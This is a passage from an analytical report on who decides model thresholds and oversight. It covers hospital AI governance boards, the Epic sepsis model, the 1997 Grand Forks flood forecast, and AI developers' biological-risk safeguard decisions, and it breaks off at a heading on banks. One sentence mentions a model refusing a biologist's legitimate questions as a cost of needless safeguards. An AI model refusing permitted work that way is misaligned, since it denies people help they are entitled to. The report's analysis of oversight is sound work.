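The committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI inside a device approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well established. This saves effort, but approval may be weaker evidence than a hospital assumes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found published trials or papers for very few of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. An approved device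 could also fail on one hospital's old scanner, and the hospital can stop using it there even if it can't change the model.

Liao and colleagues also admit that some models may never reach the committee. If a vendor builds a prediction into a larger product and doesn't market it as an algorithm, it may not occur to anyone to submit it.

By 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one rejection across nine applications. Liao and colleagues cite replacements and retirements as proof that monitoring works. One retired model predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra physician. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its regular staffing and no longer needed the forecast. Noticing this is much easier than noticing that a model has begun to miss sick patients. The paper defines retirement to exclude removal for errors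 or poor performance, and its tally includes no such removal. The rejection is better evidence, because the reviewers discovered the model's poor performance before it could affect anyone's care.

### Duke's checkpoints

Duke University Health System reviews its models at several checkpoints between development and use, and can stop a model at any of them. The process is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) oversight. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that it covered 52 models when Duke published its account. With that many models, a fixed sequence of checks helps because no project depends on a committee member remembering to ask for the next test.

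Some projects go through an earlier selection by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff submit ideas that match the year's priorities, 20 finalists present theirs, and executives and clinical leaders fund ten. Every team must first get approval from a leader who controls resources, such as a hospital president or division chief, so that someone can remove obstacles and pay for the tool if it works.

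Such approval does not guarantee that the right people have weighed the burdens. The heads of Duke's intensive-care unit once asked for a tool to identify low-risk heart-attack patients who didn't need intensive care. Emergency physicians would have to enter the data, although the intensive-care unit would get most of the benefit. They overwhelmingly ignored the tool and told the institute that they didn't need a "tool to tell them how to do their job." The same could happen with a threshold. A board might reasonably decide that finding one case is worth three false alarms, but if a department that had no say must handle all the false alarms, its staff may in effect set their own threshold by ignoring the alerts.

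### A threshold of 0.355 that appears as 0.50

Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan uses a model to warn staff when a dialysis patient's blood pressure is about to drop. Every 15 minutes the model estimates whether systolic pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within the next hour. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) report in *From principles to practice* that the developers set the threshold at 0.35511 to balance sensitivity (the share of positive cases the model flags) and specificity (the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged). Both were 85.8% on the test data. The software rescales the scores so that the threshold appears as 0.50 on the dashboard.

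This makes the display easier to use because nobody has to remember an awkward number, and staff who use several models could have the same dividing line on all of them. If the developers retrain the model and its threshold moves to 0.41, the nurses don't have to learn a new rule.

A clinician who reads the displayed number as a probability can overestimate the risk. If the model's own score is calibrated, a patient shown at 0.50 has a 35.5% risk of a drop in blood pressure. A physician who would slow the treatment only if the risk were above 40% would therefore slow it for this patient, whose risk is below that cutoff. The relative error also varies along the scale. If the software rescales the scores along two straight lines that meet at the threshold, a score of 0.18 appears as 0.25, which overstates the risk by about 40%, while a score of 0.68 appears as 0.75, which overstates it by about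 10%.

Changes to the threshold would also be hard to interpret. If the hospital raised it from 0.355 to 0.45, the number on the dashboard would drop from 0.53 to 0.44 for a patient whose score stayed at 0.40. A nurse comparing the two numbers might conclude that the patient was getting better.

Even the original score may not be a probability in daily use. Every flagged patient has a score of at least 0.355, so if the model were calibrated, at least 35.5% of its alerts would be true. The actual share depends on how often blood pressure drops. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85.8%, only 24% of alerts are true if a drop follows 5% of the updates. Flagged patients' scores are too high on average if a drop follows fewer than about 8% of updates. A board needs that rate from the hospital's own dialysis unit before it can tell staff what the score means.

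A four-hour dialysis session has 16 updates. If 14.2% of the updates with no drop in blood pressure ahead cause an alert, a patient whose pressure stays normal throughout will set off two or three false alerts per session. Choosing the alert threshold by balancing sensitivity and specificity, for example by maximising Youden's index, doesn't involve asking the nurses whether that many false alerts is acceptable.

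Liu and colleagues list the disclosure of thresholds among the questions that general principles do not settle. They present their examples as illustrations and do not claim to have validated the approach. The simplest remedy may be to show only a risk category, as Duke's coloured cards did, or to label the number as an index and print the observed rate of drops beside it.

### The Epic sepsis model

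The Epic sepsis model is the best-known case of hospitals adopting a vendor's model and threshold without adequate local testing. Hospitals were already using it on patients when an external validation published in 2021, cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance and not much better than chance (0.50).

The vendor knew how it had built the model, and each hospital knew its own patients, but testing the model required both kinds of knowledge. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists the case among four examples of what it calls an accountability vacuum, where it isn't clear who must validate, monitor and correct a clinical AI system.

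Changing the threshold could not have fixed an AUROC of 0.63. A lower threshold would have found more sepsis but raised a great many false alarms, and a higher one would have missed more patients. With a result like this, a board has to reject the model or ask for a better one. If the ranking is good but the alerts are too frequent, changing the threshold may be enough. A board can tell which problem it has from a silent trial, but not from a ward's complaint that the alarms are useless.

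Epic has since revised the model so that each health system tunes it on its own past patients. In Wong and colleagues' evaluation, the second version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This is a large improvement, although differences in patients and methods may account for part of it.

Hospitals still had to choose their own threshold after the revision. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cutoff of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic's recommended cutoff of 25 would therefore catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, while at Emory it would catch more than 60% but produce more alerts than a cutoff of 37. Neither result is wrong in itself, but a board that adopts 25 without testing it locally doesn't know which one it will get. It can find out by running a silent trial, like the one at Tufts, before staff see any alerts.

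Hussein and colleagues suggest that models built in-house need a larger governance structure than commercial ones. That makes sense for development, which the vendor of a commercial model has already done. Judging by the Epic case, though, purchased models need the larger structure for local testing, because a hospital knows much less about how they can fail.

### How many hospitals have boards and test their models

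Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of 2,203 American hospitals surveyed in 2025 used some form of AI. The share using generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes, had more than doubled in a year to 77%. Boards that learned to review AI by working on risk scores now also have to review generative AI, which has no threshold to set.

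In the American Hospital Association's survey from the year before, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI said that a committee or task force for such models was accountable for evaluating them. Department heads were accountable in 60%, a more general committee on decision-support software in 56%, and information technology staff in 41%. About three quarters of the hospitals named more than one of these, and 3% named none. Several reviewers may catch more errors than one, but each may assume that another has tested the model.

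The survey also asked what share of a hospital's predictive models had gone through each kind of check. These are the percentages of hospitals that had done so for most or all of their models in 2024:

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |

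Hospitals' testing of their models is improving. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* reports that in 2023, 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. But in 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so in those hospitals either nobody knew or the knowledge was in another department.

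The figures for hospital systems may also overstate how much testing is done locally. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question was about tests on data from the hospital or its health system. A small hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients in a city 100 miles away.

Other surveys count looser forms of governance. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that nearly 70% of chief financial officers in a 2025 survey of 233 health systems had some governance structure for AI, up from 40% the year before. Such a structure could be a board that can switch models off, or a policy document. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 93% of health systems in another survey used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated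 data environment for testing it. A board without one may have little evidence beyond the vendor's own figures.

Hussein and colleagues reviewed 29 published guides to governing AI in healthcare. The guides generally recommend that a board include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patient representatives. UW Health's committee nearly matches this list, although Liao and colleagues mention patients only as people whom governance should protect. Patients could help set a threshold, since they bear the harm of missed cases and unnecessary treatment and may weigh the two differently from a physician.

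### Oversight after launch

Published studies cover the period before launch much better than the years after it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for research on clinical AI after development and included 18 studies in their review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Only some of these followed a model in live use, and most of that evidence came from radiology and from rich countries. The review found that monitoring led to action more readily when it was tied to a procedure for correcting the model and to people with the authority to carry out that procedure.

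A more alarming report from November 2026, Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check which deployments it covered or what it counted as a formal mechanism. The title also overstates the finding, because a paper about a model's launch may not mention a committee that exists. Clinicians do continue to review models at some hospitals, as UW Health's sub-committees show.

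The finding fits other evidence that hospitals prepare less thoroughly for what happens after launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the systems went live or began their pilots, data protection and purchasing were more complete than staff preparation, local validation, and rules for monitoring and stopping the system. Two deployments are a small sample, and the researchers did not test whether different people would have scored the checklist alike. The pattern is still plausible, because hospitals have long had departments for purchasing and data protection, while rules for stopping a model are new and may be no one's responsibility.

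A rule for stopping a model matters because a hospital may need to stop one suddenly. Michigan's pause of the first Epic model's alerts in April 2020 depended on nurses complaining and someone listening. A written rule could, for example, pause the alerts automatically if their number doubles within a week, and require a data scientist and a physician to find the cause before anyone turns them back on. The board would have to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk pausing a model that is right or running one that is wrong.

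### How small hospitals manage

Small hospitals have fewer people and less money for AI governance. Advisory Board (2025) summarises a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their 2026 budgets for information technology quality or safety on AI governance, compared with 2.3% for small hospitals. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the gap in dollars must be far wider. Of all respondents, 80% said vendors' claims were difficult to verify without formal governance.

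In the 2024 survey, 85% of the small hospitals that had predictive AI got at least some of it from their record-software company. The company can test a model on millions of patients, but as Michigan and Emory showed, an average over many hospitals doesn't give the right threshold for any one of them.

More expertise would solve only part of the problem, because a small hospital also has too few patients. Suppose a 25-bed hospital admits 80 patients a month and four of them have sepsis. It would need ten months to collect 40 cases, and its estimate of the model's sensitivity would still be uncertain by about plus or minus 13 percentage points. A large hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month could reach the same precision in under two weeks. Small hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results with similar neighbours, but this would hide any differences between them, such as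 a laboratory that reports results late. Alarm rates are easier to measure, since a ward can count its alerts within a few weeks without knowing who had sepsis.

Hussein and colleagues found that most published guides assume the staff and budget of a large academic centre. They propose five levels of governance, from improvised to leading, so that a hospital can set a target that fits its resources. In interviews they cite, researchers found that even academic centres varied. Some had well-defined procedures for evaluating AI, some had emerging ones, and some had arrangements that the researchers called interpersonal. If such an arrangement depends on a physician knowing which data scientist to call, it is a form of transactive memory, and the hospital may lose it when either of them leaves.

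### Whether boards catch errors or help patients

The case reports come from well-resourced university and specialist hospitals, and mostly from people who built or run the programmes they describe. Duke's innovation institute alone had a budget of about $3 million and 11 full-time staff. Hospitals whose boards approved a harmful model, or stopped meeting after a year, have less reason to publish, so the reports are poor evidence of how often boards make good decisions. They are still good evidence that a board can work in a certain way, and other hospitals can copy details such as Toronto's menu of thresholds.

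The surveys cover far more hospitals than the case reports but collect much less detail about each one. A hospital that reports having a committee may have one that rejects a third of the models it reviews or one that has never rejected any. Even the rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a high rate could mean that the board is strict or that the proposals are bad.

None of these case reports or surveys compares what happens to patients with and without a board. Such a comparison would be difficult even with good records, because hospitals with boards tend to be larger, richer and part of hospital systems, so their patients might do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the board. A board also changes which models a hospital uses, so researchers would have to count both the patients spared a bad model and those who waited longer for a good one. *Artificial intelligence and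 digital health equity* calls for research on which oversight structures, including audits and monitoring, lead to fairer outcomes. Such research is unusual in the field. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 5 of 18 studies of AI tools in real use reported following a formal framework for introducing them.

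It would be much easier to test whether boards notice errors. Researchers could give several boards the same file on a model with a known flaw and count how many find it, much as the experiments on individual clinicians used planted errors. Hussein and colleagues mention a suitable flaw. In one widely used public collection of medical images, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss untreated patients. A data scientist can discover that the model relies on the tube, and a physician knows that the tube means someone has already made the diagnosis. If some boards had both data scientists and physicians and others had only one of the two, the test would also show how much having both matters.

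## Case reports outside medicine: flood forecasts and biological risk at AI developers

A hospital board can compare a model's scores with what happened to hundreds of past patients. People who forecast record floods have far fewer past cases, and AI developers judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have no known case. In both flood forecasting and AI development, someone still has to decide how much protection is enough, and usually one group understands the model while another understands the harm.

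### The 49-foot forecast

In April 1997 the Red River of the North flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The flood caused $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two cities, according to the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review, though nobody died as a direct result.

At the end of February, the Weather Service had predicted that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with a normal amount. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. City officials added a three-foot buffer to the higher forecast and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), but the river rose to 54.35 feet.

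The officials knew what a flood would destroy, but they needed the forecasters to tell them how far off the 49-foot forecast might be. The forecasters gave general cautions but no number, though they could have worked one out from their own records. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, counts 12 outlooks for East Grand Forks from 1980 to 1997, and the river reached or passed the higher figure in six of those years. Without 1997, the record was five in 11, so 49 feet had roughly an even chance of being too low. Past forecasts there had also missed by about 10%, which is 4.9 feet on a forecast of 49.

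A rough calculation shows the risk to the dikes. If 4.9 feet was a typical error (one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution centred on 49 feet), the river had a 27% chance of rising above 52 feet. If only one forecast in 20 missed by more than 4.9 feet, the chance was still about 12%. With $3.6 billion at stake, a 12% chance is an expected loss of more than $400 million. For comparison, the February outlook helped the Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for early flood work. Nobody in Grand Forks had the figures to make this comparison. It doesn't prove that building higher dikes was the right choice, because they might have failed too.

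### How one number hardened

Roger Pielke, who studies how governments use science, examined the question of responsibility in *Who decides?* (1999). His analysis, quoted in *El Niño Policy Issues* from Oceanography in the 21st Century, draws on interviews with local decision-makers a month after the flood. Some had read the two figures as a range and expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others thought 49 feet was the maximum, as the *Grand Forks Herald* reported on 8 April, and some thought the crest would be exactly 49 feet. The rest allowed for errors ranging from one to six feet.

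Repetition made the figure look more certain than it was. The National Weather Service timeline shows how long it stayed the same:

| Date in April | River level (feet) | Published crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.1 | 49.0, with normal precipitation |
| 6 | 35.7 | 49.0 |
| 14 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 16, evening | 48.8 | 50.0–50.5 |
| 17, evening | 50.9 | 51.5–52.0 |
| 18, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| 18, evening | 52.6 | 54.0 |

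Between the first two rows, a blizzard dropped one to three inches of precipitation on the basin. Because this brought the total above normal, the forecasters removed the words "with normal precipitation" but kept the 49-foot figure. They needed about a week to collect the data and had not yet worked out the storm's effect, but a reader would reasonably have concluded that it made no difference. The public also didn't know that the river model had pointed to a crest well below 49 feet before the storm, or that the forecasters had been reluctant to lower the figure.

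Once the river was high, the forecast rose by half a foot or a foot at a time. The people building the dikes kept preparing to add "just one more foot", until it was too late to abandon some neighbourhoods and concentrate on saving others. The dikes failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

### Knowledge that never reached the forecasters

Most of the late increases came from the conversion of flow into river level and had little to do with how much water was coming. Forecasters first estimate the flow, then convert it into a level with a rating curve, a graph based on past measurements. No one had measured a flow this large at Grand Forks, so the forecasters' software extended the curve beyond the data. The relationship between flow and level is also unstable there. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, the same flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second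 produced levels up to six feet apart during that one month.

The Corps of Engineers had drawn a different curve for a project it never built, and that curve proved more accurate. Later analysis also found that the five bridges across the river in Grand Forks had raised the water by about 0.8 feet, but the information sheet that forecasters used for the site didn't describe them. People in the city all knew about the bridges, but hardly any of them could have known that the sheet omitted them. The case resembles the hidden-profile experiments, except that the people with the missing facts worked for different agencies and mostly weren't in the same room.

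### Who was responsible for the uncertainty

Ten years after the flood, Mayor Lynn Stauss of East Grand Forks told reporters that "we relied on that prediction" (MPR News, *Lessons from the flood*, 2007). The Weather Service said it had never presented the 49-foot forecast as something residents could completely rely on. Both statements can be true, and together they describe a decision that neither the city nor the forecasters fully made. The National Research Council's account calls this a de facto transfer of responsibility from the city to the forecasters.

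Pielke makes the Weather Service responsible for understanding and communicating the uncertainty in its forecasts, and local officials responsible for deciding how much risk the community will accept. Forecasters should not make that decision for them. The threshold rule divides responsibility in the same way, with one party vouching for the probability and the other for the costs. Pielke also advises communities to depend less on forecasts.

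Fargo, which is upstream, sacrificed certain streets to protect the rest of the city, whereas Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. Only people answerable to the residents can reasonably make such a choice, and they can't make it well if they believe that 52 feet is safe.

It is less clear whether officials would have used an error range if they had been given one. Some officials and residents told the Weather Service's reviewers that they wanted a single best estimate. Some wanted a range but would have looked only at the top of it, and others wanted a range only if it was narrow, say two feet. A plain statement may have been more effective than any of these. After a Weather Service official said in March that people would see more water than ever before, sales of flood insurance rose sharply. The forecast of 49 feet instead reassured many residents, because it was only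 0.2 feet above a flood they had already survived.

The Weather Service's newer outlooks give the probability of each crest level, using 40 years of precipitation records. The National Research Council noted in 2003 that users still had a limited understanding of these probabilities, and suggested publishing the forecasters' track record alongside them. MPR News reported that by 2007 the Weather Service had also mapped the river bottom, installed 20 more gauges and added the bridges to its model, and that its forecasters were telephoning emergency managers directly.

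Grand Forks is famous because it flooded. The Weather Service issued the same kind of outlook, without an error range, for the other forecast points on the river, and the crests there came within one or two feet of it. Single-number forecasts usually did no harm, so Grand Forks alone is poor evidence that they lead to disaster. The case does establish how the failure there happened, because the dated forecasts, the dike heights and the interviews all survive.

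### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had already described a pattern that fits the city officials. MacKenzie studied how American engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and later set out the idea in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). On a graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its making, the curve dips in the middle. The makers are fairly uncertain, because they know about the shortcuts and untested assumptions. People who rely on the technology but didn't build it are in the middle, and are the least uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are the most uncertain. Senator Barry Goldwater, for example, wanted more bombers and doubted that the missiles would hit their targets.

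On MacKenzie's account, Duke's nurses, who used Sepsis Watch every day and trusted it, would be among the people who see the least uncertainty in its output. If this is right, an organisation that wants to know how uncertain a number is should ask the people who produced it.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen disagreed, after studying scientists who build global climate models. Lahsen found it hard to separate makers from users, because many groups contribute to one model and a scientist may have built one part and taken the rest on trust. Lahsen also argued that makers are not always the best judges of their model's accuracy, because they have put years into it and their careers may depend on it. A scientist who works with observations of the atmosphere may see the model's faults more easily.

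The flood partly supports Lahsen. The forecasters made the forecast but only used the rating curve, which the US Geological Survey had built from measurements and did not normally extend beyond them. The forecasters did extend it, and for weeks they published a crest that depended on the extension. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, concludes that forecasters and officials were both committed to what they thought most likely and gave too little thought to the worst case. So the forecasters knew more about the uncertainty than the officials who used the forecast, as MacKenzie would predict, but were still too sure. Asking the forecasters about the uncertainty would have helped, but comparing their past forecasts with past floods would probably have helped more, because it doesn't depend on how confident anyone feels.

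### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

AI developers face a similar problem, but they have no equivalent of past floods to check their predictions against. A language model that answers biology questions could help students and researchers, but it could also, in principle, help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Biologists can judge which kinds of help would matter. Machine-learning staff know how to test a model and how a test can underestimate it, for example because the testers asked the questions badly. The executives who decide on the release usually rely on both groups, which puts them in the middle of MacKenzie's graph, where people perceive the least uncertainty.

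In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy to a new model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined that the model needed them. The policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, and also if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it. The third level requires stronger protection against misuse and against theft by sophisticated non-state groups. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the second level, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic theft.

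The testing involved Anthropic staff and outside biosecurity specialists. In one common type of study, people without expert training attempt a planning task, some with the model and some with only the internet, and specialists grade the results. Anthropic's policy provided for advice from inside and outside the company, and left the final decision to the chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer. Nobody involved needed to know everything, but these two executives had to judge whether "not ruled out" fairly summarized the others' findings.

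### Why the default matters so much

Small studies can rarely rule out a risk. Suppose 30 people try a task with a model's help and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 people, all of whom would have to fail. Even then, the task would be a harmless substitute for the real one, so the results might not reflect the real risk.

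Under the threshold rule, if leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards is 99 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A developer that waits for proof of danger will then act far too late, since its tests may be unable to tell a risk of 1% from one of 9%. Defaulting to safeguards makes sense for the same reason that a physician gives antibiotics at a 15% risk of sepsis. The 99 is invented, and someone who considers needless safeguards more harmful, such as a biologist whose legitimate questions the model refuses, would want a higher threshold.

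Even with this default, someone at the company still has to judge what counts as "far enough below". Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had ruled out a need for the fourth level, so it considered the model clearly safe by that standard while remaining uncertain about the third.

A precautionary default is also much easier to follow if the safeguards already exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had started preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. If it had waited, it would have had to choose in May between delaying a product and releasing it without adequate safeguards. At Grand Forks, by contrast, the Corps did not alert its construction staff to build to 54 feet until 16 April, two days before the dikes gave way.

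OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. An internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind adds its safety margin earlier, by setting the alert level in its tests below the capability it considers dangerous.

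### Developers as judges of their own products

Each of the three companies sells the model, sets the threshold, commissions the tests and interprets the results. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have long expected people independent of a model's developers to validate it.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the company for not keeping a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, its latest policy contained no public definition of the fourth.

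The company had revised the policy on 14 May, shortly before the release, and could have added the definition then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy written before anyone had used it. But if the same company can change the standard and judge whether it has met it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects the standard or weakens it. The article also notes that such policies were voluntary.

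Developers can answer that nobody else knows the models as well, and that they do bring in outside testers. The May 2025 decision is also weak evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, since Anthropic chose the more expensive option when its own policy might have let it argue for the cheaper one. The evidence is weak because the safeguards were largely ready and a reputation for caution has commercial value. It would be stronger if an outside group had seen the same results and reached its own conclusion before hearing the company's.

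### When no outcome corrects the judgement

The Weather Service learned within days that 49 feet was wrong, and the size of the error suggested that the rating curve was at fault. Learning how often floods exceed the outlooks takes much longer. Floods exceeded the higher figure in six of 12 outlooks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%, so 17 years of records established only roughly that the higher figure was a median.

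An AI developer may never learn whether its experts judged a model's biological risk correctly. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 2% chance of leading to an attack each year. Their 10% estimate should fall to 9.8% after one year without an attack, and only to 8.3% after ten. If the safeguards work, ten years without an attack are even weaker evidence about whether the model needed them. If an attack did happen, investigators might not be able to find out whether a model had contributed.

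The flood report can explain a known error. A report on a decision about biological risk can show who took part, what the default was and whether the company followed its own policy, but readers can't infer from the absence of a disaster that the company judged the risk correctly. They also can't tell from one cautious decision what the company would do if the safeguards weren't ready and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

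Some parts of the judgement can still be checked. Outsiders can try to break the safeguards and count how often they succeed. Before a study with novices begins, biologists can write down how well they expect each group to do, and the results will show within weeks whose expectations were too confident. A developer that kept such records for several models would have something like the Weather Service's table of past outlooks, although it would cover only the tests, not the danger itself.

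## Rules and official guidance: who is made responsible

An AI developer that assesses biological risk largely follows rules it wrote itself. Hospitals, medical software makers and banks also answer to public authorities, which differ on who should combine knowledge of the model with knowledge of the field. For much clinical software, the FDA relies on the clinician who reads the recommendation. The European Union divides the duty between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. American bank supervisors rely on independent experts to challenge the model.

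### The FDA's test for clinical software

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, takes some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
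2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 4 deals directly with divided knowledge. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance. For example, a physician reading a sepsis score would see a notice if the patient had had no blood count.

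In one FDA example, a developer trains a program to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, using 100,000 cases from ten clinics. But the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program takes from the patient's record, how the cases were distributed by clinic, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables led to a recommendation. A physician therefore can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients, so the program remains a device regardless of the size of its training set.

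The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device, because it reasons that people over-rely more on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider anything else. One example is software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and sounds an alarm.

The 2026 version, issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes since 2022. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. A program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke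 from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not the risk in the next 24 hours.

Someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate. With software, this will often be the developer, who makes that judgment before the patient arrives. The physician reviewing the recommendation must then think of alternatives that the screen doesn't show.

The FDA also moved most of its discussion of time pressure from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, according to the National Law Review. This makes little difference to a sepsis alarm, because software has to meet all four criteria.

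The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. The test concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA says some developers may need to check whether users understand the software, but it does not ask for proof that clinicians catch the software's mistakes. Clinicians often followed wrong advice in experiments, so a program could pass the test and still mislead many of its users.

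In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of grading devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

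### The EU AI Act: duties for the supplier and the hospital

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places its main duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 settled doubts about whether such devices count as high-risk.

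Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on that output, override it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act therefore makes the deployer responsible for switching off a failing model. That responsibility is less clear in the American guidance on clinical software and in most hospitals' own arrangements.

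The provider has to pass on what the model experts know, and the hospital has to find people who can use it, but neither article requires a physician to become a model expert. How much competence is enough remains open. A half-day course could teach physicians to read a sepsis score correctly, but probably not to recognise that the score is three times too high at their hospital.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the promised standards for high-risk systems,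 the one on quality management, had been published.

Many models may be exempt from the duties for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption extends to new copies of the same model. If a sepsis model first went on sale in July 2028, a hospital could therefore buy it in 2032 and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

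The exemption gives suppliers a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even though distribution shift is a reason to update them. Whether retraining a model on data from newer patients counts as a significant design change may depend on how much else changes with it.

The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support this understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent. A hospital might try to meet this requirement by training one official overseer for each model, while the physicians who act on the scores get only a short introduction.

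The division of duties for medical devices could still change. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could keep its duty under the Act while the supplier answers only under device law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would go further and change the list of product laws on which the high-risk category depends. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where neither article applies directly. The same move for medical devices would also remove the hospital's duty under Article 26.

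### Effective challenge in banks

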